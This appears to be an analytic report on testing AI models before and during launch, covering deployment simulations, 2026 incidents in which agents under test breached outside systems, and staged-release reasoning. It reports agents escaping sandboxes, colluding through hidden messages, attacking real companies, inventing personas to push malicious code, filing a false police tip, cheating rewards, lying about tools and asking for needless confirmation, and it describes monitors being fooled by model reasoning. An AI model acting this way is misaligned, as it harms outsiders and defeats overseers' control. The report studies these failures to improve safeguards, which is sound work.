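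That comparison somewhat overstates the newer method's advantage. It covers only forbidden content, because OpenAI has no Challenging Prompts for behavior such as lying about tools. When smaller changes are included, the newer method gets 20 of 27 right and the Challenging Prompts get 16. Three of the six large changes that the Challenging Prompts missed were in extremist content. The prompts had not drawn such content from any of the models, so they could not predict a change in it. This is a real weakness, but the comparison counts it three times.

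Evaluation awareness was about as low in the simulation as in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. The figure was between 98.9% and 100% for traditional evaluations, many of which had obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of simulated ones, and more than 60% of the samples from tests for scheming or cheating.

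Li and colleagues found that models respond to the style of whichever model wrote the earlier replies in a conversation, even when up to nine of the latest messages are replaced. In OpenAI's awareness experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had begun itself. Before a real launch, the new model would be continuing its predecessor's conversations, and the change of style partway through might reveal that it was being tested. The effect may be small between two models from one company, since Li and colleagues measured differences between companies' models, but OpenAI's experiment did not test it.

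### Where the simulation failed

Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, Williams and colleagues committed to testing whether the simulation predicted misbehavior better than simply assuming that every kind would stay exactly as common as it had been with GPT-5.2. Overall, it did not. The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three).

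The simulation beat the no-change assumption for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
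| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while presenting it as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. At 100 million replies a day, OpenAI would have expected 1,700 cases daily and got 35,200. This deceit is fairly harmless, but a developer that underestimated the rate of dangerous medical advice as badly might approve a launch it would otherwise have stopped.

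To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the prompts were the real ones, any difference from its original behavior had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from there. OpenAI had generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's, and the simulated tools did not always work like the real ones. With a perfect imitation of ChatGPT, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. However, the 2.5 figure is a calculation about an improved system, and nobody has yet shown that accuracy in a forecast for a new launch.

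Calculator hacking is also the study's main evidence that the method can find new problems. The behavior first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues' audit found it when they later simulated that model's launch, though by then they knew it existed. The GPT-5.4 audit could not add to this evidence, because they found no new kind of misbehavior in that model's real conversations either. The method therefore has one success, in retrospect, with a problem common enough to be easy to find.

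Even for GPT-5.4, some of the forecasts came after launch. Williams and colleagues registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The first set beat the estimates from Challenging Prompts for seven of nine kinds of forbidden content, but that advantage could easily have been luck (p = 0.13). The second set, which the main analysis uses, had a clearer advantage, but it shrank when the team corrected a mistake that had made the older tests look worse. A developer deciding whether to launch can use only forecasts made before the launch, and the evidence for those is still thin.

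OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At 100 million messages a day, a failure slightly rarer than that would happen almost 500 times a day.

### What better testing can move to before launch

A developer can now expect to find some failures before launch that it would once have learned about from users. These happen at least once in 200,000 replies, arise in the sort of conversation people already have, and are ones a grader can recognize in a single reply. One example is lying about tools, which became three times as common with GPT-5.4, a rise the simulation forecast almost exactly. Another is probably the excessive flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025, if someone thinks to grade for it.

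Most everyday failures that affect many people are of this kind, so finding them earlier could prevent a good deal of harm after launch, but only if the developer fixes what it finds or delays the release. A forecast can't ensure that the developer will do either.

Rare failures are harder to find before launch. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a developer would need to simulate 30 million. After launch, with 100 million conversations a day, the same failure would happen about ten times on the first day. Finding a rude answer at that point does little damage, but even one occurrence is unacceptable if the failure is working instructions for a biological weapon, so the developer has to rely on capability tests, red-teaming and forecasts of the kind Jones and colleagues make. These methods target the worst cases, so they can find failures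 too rare for a random sample, though they can't show that none remain.

Replaying old conversations is also little help with uses that people have not yet tried. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, to see whether outsiders could do the same work without OpenAI's data. For ordinary chat, the old conversations were a fair guide to how recent models behave. For the six kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. Few people were using agents in 2023, so the old conversations contain little that would prompt these kinds of misbehavior. A developer working from 2026 conversations would have the same difficulty with a model that makes some new use possible in 2027.

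Agents are also hard to test because their behavior depends on files, websites and other programs that change from hour to hour. Williams and colleagues used a second model to imitate these, drawing on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They asked a third model to pick the real session from a pair in which the other was simulated. At first it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitator a copy of the original code, records of past tool responses and read-only access to some services, this rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. Connecting the unreleased agent to live systems would have made the test perfectly realistic from the start, but the agent could then have leaked data or deleted files.

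## Control risks during training, testing and internal use

An agent can leak data or delete files as soon as somebody runs it, and a thief can copy a model as soon as its weights exist. METR argued in January 2025 that testing at launch is therefore too late, but it cited no incidents. By the end of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had all reported incidents in which models under test took harmful actions on the live internet.

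### METR's argument

METR considers powerful AI more like a dangerous pathogen or nuclear technology than a car, because it can put the public at risk as soon as someone possesses it. Carmakers can leave crash tests until shortly before the sale because a car mainly endangers the people who use it.

Theft is the clearest example. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge and without the safeguards on the developer's servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Testing may show how much harm a stolen model could do, but neither testing nor taking the model out of use stops the theft.

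Employees might also misuse a model, for ideological or practical reasons. METR adds that the public probably does not want a few people secretly deciding how to use an extremely powerful system. Finally, an AI agent might pursue goals that nobody gave it. It might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or recruit human supporters, and some of this could happen during training.

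A test at launch would come too late for these dangers, because even a perfect test cannot prevent harm done before it begins. In a hypothetical timetable, a developer finishes training a model on 1 March, gives it to staff on 8 March, starts safety tests on 18 May and launches on 1 June. By the time the tests begin, a thief has had 78 days to steal the weights, and employees and agents have had 71 days to do damage.

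METR still wants developers to test models before launch, since this can stop outsiders from using them for cybercrime or to spread knowledge of weapons of mass destruction. But it wants tests for dangerous capabilities to happen earlier, before widespread internal use at the latest. It also recommends that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and not build one that the available safeguards can't handle. METR says developers should secure the weights of their existing models before making more powerful ones, and monitor how staff and agents use their models.

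Finally, METR proposes that developers publish how they decide whether to build larger models, that they report dangerous capabilities, and that they protect whistleblowers better. METR concedes that openness sometimes conflicts with security, because keeping a model secret helps protect it from theft.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited number of staff began to use the model, it often kept looking for a way past restrictions, where earlier models usually gave up. OpenAI's evaluations had not captured this problem.

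In one internal test, OpenAI told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only on Slack, the company's messaging service. But the benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), then posted the results on GitHub. On another task, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private answers.

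The leak did only slight harm, as far as is known, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, other people working on the benchmark had already seen the model's technique, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

OpenAI paused internal access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that reviews whole sessions rather than single actions, since a series of harmless-looking steps can lead to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

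Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. One missed command would have stopped every program the model was able to stop on that machine, but it timed out, so its low rating seems partly due to luck. The replay also used kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about, so it was a weak test of how the safeguards would handle new ones.

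OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It has not published the date of the pause or how long the failures went unnoticed.

### The Hugging Face breach

While that model worked under its new monitor, other OpenAI models were taking cybersecurity tests without one. The main test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. In each task, an agent must find and exploit flaws in software. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers get.

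OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and began searching other companies' systems for answers. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Some agents refused to take part, and one objected that the others were "clearly unethical". The break-ins did not raise the agents' scores. Most agents already had the answer that OpenAI's grader wanted, but they wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

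The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login credentials. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. One agent left the first message for others on 12 May, and an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access later that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It made repairs and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been doing.

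The agents broke into the Modal customer's application on 9 July and Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. OpenAI discovered the activity on 19 July, after another alert. It later calculated that its existing system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach if the system had been switched on for these tests.

One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). But most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a test at launch would never have taken place for it.

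### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations in a total of six runs. The tests came from an outside company, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular had left them connected.

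In the most damaging case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. It took login credentials and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting website removed it about an hour later. An internal research model broke into a third organization's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

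The earliest of these three cases dated from April, and Anthropic found them all on 24 July. The two organizations it initially managed to contact had not noticed anything. In August it found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI (2026) reported a similar case. Irregular told the company on 29 July that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website during a misconfigured test.

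Anthropic first described its cases as more an operational failure than a model failure, but it revised that view in September. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it usually attacked anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed the situation.

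Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four cases, but it now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. Its pre-release testing had not revealed how serious these problems were. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

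### The UK AI Security Institute's test

UK AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* explains that the testers deliberately gave the agents internet access, as a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorized.

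Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

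AISI had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and mistakes in the instructions made some runs look impossible to complete by permitted means. Those mistakes only partly explain what happened, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had everything they needed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the exercise as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

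The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within about an hour.

AISI stresses that the public could not use either model in the form AISI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol was public, but with its filters on. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to invited organizations, for defensive security work, and without the filters on its public counterpart, Fable 5. AISI's test conditions were therefore closer to those organizations' access than to the public's.

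### Anthropic's October review

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reviews less serious cases in which models ran commands on a server they should have left alone, obtained restricted data, worked around limits on a web tool and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

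Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page had a form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model used it to tell the police that it recalled seeing someone near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade the model to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but did not mention forms. The police flagged the tip as spam and did not investigate it, but they called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

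This model had been public since 2025, and its task had nothing to do with hacking. A developer's own tests can therefore harm outsiders even when the model is old and the work is routine.

### What the 2026 cases show

The table shows the time to discovery and whether each model was public. "Discovery" means when the organization running the model recognized the problem.

| Case | From first known outside action to discovery | Was the model public? |
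|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not disclosed | No |
| Hugging Face breach | 10 days | The main model was not; GPT-5.6 Sol was |
| Anthropic's four cybersecurity cases | Up to about seven months | Apparently not at the time of the tests |
| UK AISI's exercise | Up to three days | Mythos 5 by invitation only; GPT-5.6 Sol was |
| False police tip | About two months | Yes |

These cases support METR's claim that harm can begin before launch, but mostly for one of the three dangers it describes, agents acting outside their limits. None of the disclosures describes a malicious employee or stolen weights, but this is only weak evidence that such incidents are rare, because a company might not notice them and would have reasons not to disclose them if it did.

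The closest case to theft of model weights came in April 2026, when *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating whether outsiders had used Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems, days after its limited release. Unauthorized access is less serious than stolen weights because the developer can cut off access but cannot recall a copy of the weights. Still, the report suggests that even a small release gives thieves more systems to target.

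The harm so far has been small. Companies lost data and credentials and had to repair their systems, but the disclosures include no injuries or large financial losses. That was partly luck, as when the maintainer spotted the malicious code. The cases also support the suspicion that incident databases miss much of what happens before launch. Two of Anthropic's victims did not know anything had happened, and Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure.

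A skeptic could argue that the cases reflect the test conditions more than the danger of the models themselves. The testers had removed safeguards, told the models to attack something and sometimes set them impossible tasks. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Internet access also mattered. Agents went out of bounds in about one in 12 of AISI's runs, all of which had internet access, compared with about one in 23,500 runs in Anthropic's first search, most of which presumably did not.

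The skeptic is right that these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. But developers have to test a model without safeguards to learn what it can do, so any serious safety effort carries some of this risk. Someone who stole the weights would not be bound by the developer's safeguards either. OpenAI's long-running model and the false police tip also show that agents can overstep on tasks unrelated to hacking.

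The organizations had also left their tests less protected than other work. OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents, but not the ExploitGym runs. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its security and later admitted that the effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its exercise in real time. Test environments probably seemed like safe places to let models misbehave, as they usually had been with weaker models.

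### Whether internal use is already deployment

Supporters of iterative deployment, the policy of releasing systems in steps and learning from each step, can cite some of this evidence. OpenAI calls its staff's use of the long-running model a deployment and says the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". On this view, the evaluations missed the failures, a few users exposed them, and OpenAI fixed them before more people had access.

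That is a fair description of the case, but it gives little support to a policy of learning from the public, because OpenAI learned what it needed from a small group of its own employees, whose access it could withdraw at any time. METR's practical advice also still holds. If internal use is a deployment, the tests, monitoring and power to pause that people expect at launch have to be ready before any employee uses the system.

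The reply is weaker for the Hugging Face breach. Nobody was relying on those agents for work, and much of the harm fell on a company that had not agreed to take part. OpenAI also did not automatically learn from what it saw. Its staff noticed the agents' messages in May, but the people who handled the July outage did not know how much the messages mattered.

### Precautions, in the order a developer needs them

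1. Secure the weights before training produces a model worth stealing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Security has to cover suppliers and testing partners too, if they have access to the model.

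2. Test the model before staff use it, starting during training, when mistakes are cheaper to correct. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards by cheating, so it discarded three days of training and changed the exercises. A later check found problems in more than 10% of its training exercises. Early tests will still miss things, as OpenAI's did with the long-running model, so passing them is no reason to skip the other precautions.

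3. Isolate tests from live systems. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run cybersecurity evaluations without internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation. They should also confirm that each task has a solution, because agents tend to look for forbidden routes when there is no permitted one. Some realism is lost this way. AISI accepts that certain tests need the internet, but will now require a reason each time. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) adds that the environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

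4. Limit what the agent is permitted to do, and tell it the limits. Anthropic recommends an instruction ("You should not access the internet") over a description ("You do not have internet access"), since a description may be wrong. A list of forbidden actions will always have gaps, as the police tip showed, so a short list of permitted ones is safer. Technical controls should enforce the most important limits, because the long-running model ignored an instruction that was perfectly clear.

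5. Monitor the agent while it works. Anthropic's new monitor can block an action, end the task and alert a person, whereas its earlier checks mostly came after the fact and covered only a sample of transcripts. The monitor should look at actions and network traffic as well as the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tried some of its newer after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 case, they missed it because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

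6. Decide in advance what will trigger a pause, and who can order one. OpenAI's staff had an alert on 27 June and let the evaluation run. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, uncertainty is a reason to stop, where in June it had been a reason to carry on.

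## Decide what can be learned from a limited release and what must be settled first

Even a developer that takes all these precautions will miss some failures, because its staff do not use a model the way the public does. It can give outsiders access gradually and fix problems before more people use the model. This works well for some risks, but badly for failures that are intolerable even once or that would never occur in a small group of early users.

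### OpenAI's case for learning from release

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in steps because it feared malicious uses, even though the model could write only a few coherent paragraphs. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, recounts that the company first gave selected news outlets a demonstration version, then released a partial version, and months later the full model. Many academics thought the company was exaggerating the danger, some suspected a publicity stunt, and the feared misuse did not happen.

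The next lesson came from GPT-3, which OpenAI began offering to software developers through an online interface in June 2020. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company had prepared mainly for influence operations, such as campaigns of misleading political text. Over two years, it stopped hundreds of people or groups from misusing the model for much more varied purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

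As a safeguard, OpenAI limited the length of the model's answers because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the limits hardly affected how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

This is good evidence that a developer can misjudge which kinds of misuse will be common. It is weaker evidence that influence operations were rare, because competent propagandists try to look like ordinary customers, while spam about pills is easy to recognize.

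In 2025, OpenAI made a general argument from these lessons in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a person) to arrive in a sudden jump, but it now expects a series of systems, each more useful than the last. If progress is continuous in this way, today's system has problems similar to the next one's, and releasing it is a way to discover them. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

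OpenAI allowed for exceptions if a future model's risks became unacceptable. The company might then restrict the model to trusted users or release only tools the model had developed.

### Objections to OpenAI's account

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed the company's account of GPT-2. OpenAI had attributed its caution in 2019 to the old belief in a sudden jump. Nolan quotes Brundage, who was closely involved in the discussions at the time, as saying that the belief played no part and that the release was itself an example of iterative deployment, since OpenAI released the model in increments and shared what it learned at each step.

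If people remember delaying GPT-2 as an embarrassing overreaction, the next employee who wants to delay a release may have to prove that disaster is imminent. Brundage called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". He does not oppose learning from release, and he was the first author of OpenAI's 2022 report.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, that the worries about GPT-2 look silly only in hindsight. OpenAI was testing whether the model was harmless while it could still change course. If its staff had put the chance of serious misuse at 5%, the caution could have been worthwhile even though nothing bad would have happened 19 times out of 20.

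Other critics point out that iterative deployment is convenient for a company that makes money from releases. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, called OpenAI's document "an excuse to dump stuff in the real world". Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on long-term risks, left in 2024 and complained that safety had lost out to "shiny products".

OpenAI had partly answered this objection in 2022. Its customers strongly preferred models trained to follow users' intentions, and the company had developed that training for safety research. So safety and profit sometimes favor the same work. But OpenAI conceded that more powerful systems will often take longer to evaluate, which delays revenue. Safety and profit therefore conflict when a release shows that the next one should be delayed.

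A developer's commercial motive is a reason to ask it to write down, before each release, what would make it stop, but it does not make the argument for iterative deployment wrong. Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment at present, with proper precautions, but only if developers also use it to work out when to stop. He also thinks OpenAI overlooks some effects of releasing a model. ChatGPT set off a rush of spending on AI, some of it on OpenAI itself, and this may have mattered more for safety than anything OpenAI learned from the chatbot's users.

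### A staged release in numbers

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and fails in 1 of every 100,000. The developer notices the problem after 50 failures and then needs three days to fix it.

If everyone gets the chatbot at once, it fails 1,000 times a day. The alarm comes after 72 minutes and about 50 failures, and another 3,000 failures occur during the three-day repair, for a total of about 3,050. If a random 1% of users get the chatbot first, it fails 10 times a day. The alarm comes after five days and 50 failures, and another 30 occur during the repair, for a total of 80. The developer can then give everyone the repaired version. Delaying the full release by these eight days prevents 97% of the failures.

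In general, if the alarm comes after *A* cases, there are *f* failures a day and the repair takes *R* days, then

total cases = *A* + *f* × *R*

Both releases produce the same 50 cases before the alarm. The staged release reduces cases only during the repair period, so it helps most when the developer is slow to respond. Making the first group even smaller achieves little. With 0.1% of users, the total falls only from 80 to 53, and the alarm takes 50 days to go off.

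A small release can also end before a rare failure appears. A failure that occurs once in 100 million conversations would happen about once a day after full release. Two weeks with 1% of users would produce only 14 million conversations, so the chance of seeing the failure would be about 13%.

### Where this reasoning breaks down

The calculation assumes that the first 50 cases are acceptable if they help the developer learn about the problem. That may be reasonable if the chatbot gives someone a bad recipe, but not if each failure kills a person, because a later fix can't undo a death. Even if the developer reacts to the first death, the formula gives 31 deaths among the 1% of users (1 + 10 × 3).

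Harm can also take time to appear. Suppose the failure is a security hole in software that the system writes, and each hole takes 60 days to come to light. The developer sees two quiet weeks with 1% of users and gives the system to everyone. The fiftieth case comes to light on day 65, and the developer finishes the repair on day 68. By then there have been 54,140 cases, of which 54,000 came after the full release. If *L* is the delay before a failure comes to light, and the number of users stays the same, then

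total cases = *A* + *f* × (*L* + *R*)

If the developer had kept the release at 1% of users throughout, there would have been 680 cases. Each stage therefore has to last longer than the harm takes to appear.

Attackers may also be missing from the first group. A random 1% of the public includes about 1% of the criminals, but a list of vetted companies should include hardly any. If those companies never use the model to attack anyone, the developer learns very little about what criminals would do with it. And an attacker who has found a way around the safeguards may keep quiet about it until the full release.

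A developer cannot recall published weights, so it has to learn what it can from a limited release before publishing them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that users can also remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Open weights still have benefits, including private hosting and some kinds of safety research. Mowshowitz argues that developers can responsibly move faster with closed models because they have better options if something goes wrong.

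Finally, the calculation assumes that the system fails as often in a small release as in a large one. A model with goals of its own might behave well for as long as people can catch and stop it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses its model Claude Mythos Preview, accepts that this is possible in principle. Such a model might do nothing wrong, or nothing that anyone would notice, for many months after public release, so a clean record would not be enough to show that it was safe. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for its earlier models, because they were not good enough at concealment to avoid detection.

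### The argument that the first attempt must succeed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think this last problem is fatal. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly as follows:

1. Developers train AI systems without being able to choose their goals precisely, so a system far more capable than people would probably want something its makers did not intend.
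2. Such a system could defeat any attempt to stop it, and humanity would not survive.
3. Developers can therefore learn from their mistakes only while their systems are too weak to win.
4. Their safety methods must then work on the first system that is strong enough, because nobody would be left to try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot retrieve once it has left. They think a staged release would not help, because it limits how many people talk to the system, but a sufficiently capable system might need only one conversation or one computer to cause harm.

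People who expect gradual progress reply that the first system strong enough to win will closely resemble slightly weaker ones that developers will have already studied. They also expect models to get better at deception gradually, so people should catch some clumsy attempts before any model is skilled enough to hide them. Anthropic similarly expects that heavy use would have produced warning signs if its earlier models had consistently pursued dangerous goals. It saw none, so it concludes that its methods tend not to produce such models.

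The incidents of 2026 give this reply some support. Agents broke into other companies' systems while they were still too weak to do great damage, and developers changed their precautions as a result.

But recent progress has not always been gradual. The jump in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than those between Anthropic's previous releases, so the company gave less weight than before to its argument from earlier models. AISI says the gains in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed in April 2026 were among the largest it has seen. In 2025, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are small, and he doubted that OpenAI's changes would always be small.

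Even perfectly smooth progress would not fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because a model that improves gradually still becomes powerful enough to be dangerous at some particular point. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a model's behavior just before that point is a good guide to its behavior just afterwards. For ordinary faults, such as lying about the use of tools, it probably is. But a safe model and one waiting for a chance to do harm would both behave well beforehand, so good behavior is no evidence of which one the developer has.

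Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion also depends on two disputed claims, that training will produce such goals and that nobody could stop the system. A developer can reject their near-certainty and still take the risk seriously. But it needs evidence other than good behavior in a limited release, such as studies of the model's internal workings. It also needs controls that would still work if the model turned against it.

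### A rule for sorting risks

A limited release reduces the number of failures a day, but that may not be enough if each one is catastrophic, the harm takes months to appear, or the developer cannot stop it. For each risk, the developer should consider how bad the worst case could be, whether it could reverse the harm, and how quickly it would notice the harm.

If even a single case of some harm would be intolerable, the developer should settle the risk before giving access to anyone who might cause that harm. Settling the risk means showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability, or that its safeguards withstand serious attempts to break them. If the developer can show neither, it should withhold the model.

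If single failures are tolerable but the developer could not stop them, it should settle the risk before taking an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights. If it could stop them but would not learn of them in time, it should extend the limited release or find the failures another way, such as by paying people to attack the system. It can leave the remaining risks to a limited release.

| Risk | Worst single case | Can the developer reverse it? | Would a limited release reveal it in time? |
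|---|---|---|---|
| Rude chatbot | An upset user | Mostly, by restoring the earlier version and apologizing | Yes, within days |
| Help with cyberattacks | A hospital or power grid stops working | Partly, since it can cut off access and victims can repair systems, but stolen data stays stolen | Probably not, since vetted users seldom attack anyone |
| Help with biological weapons | An epidemic | No | No |

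A developer can deal with rudeness during a limited release. Testing for it beforehand is reasonable because it takes little effort, but delaying a launch for months to remove the last rude reply would take time away from work on more serious risks.

Biological weapons are at the other extreme, and the developer has to settle this risk before launch. Vetted biologists could tell the developer whether a model is useful in the laboratory, but their good conduct would not show what a terrorist could do with it. An epidemic might also be under way before anyone traced it to the model. The developer can still give vetted scientists fuller access, as Anthropic does, but it has to get the vetting and security right first, because it might not catch a mistake in time.

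Cyberattacks are the hardest of the three to classify. Most do limited damage, but a few could be disastrous, and the same skill that helps a criminal break into a program helps its owner find and fix the flaw. So a limited release can also make the eventual launch less dangerous if defenders get the model first and repair their software before attackers have anything similar. This works only if defenders make the repairs faster than equally capable models spread.

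### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried this approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's staff used the model first, and the company then gave access to a few organizations, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, under a program called Project Glasswing. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement over earlier models in simulated attacks with many steps. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned the model might power cyberattacks if software makers could not first test it against their own defenses.

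The unauthorized access that Anthropic investigated that month reportedly began on the day of the announcement. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat guessed the model's location, with help from a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. They apparently did not use the model for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If 2,000 people each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 86%.

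Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws of varying severity in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

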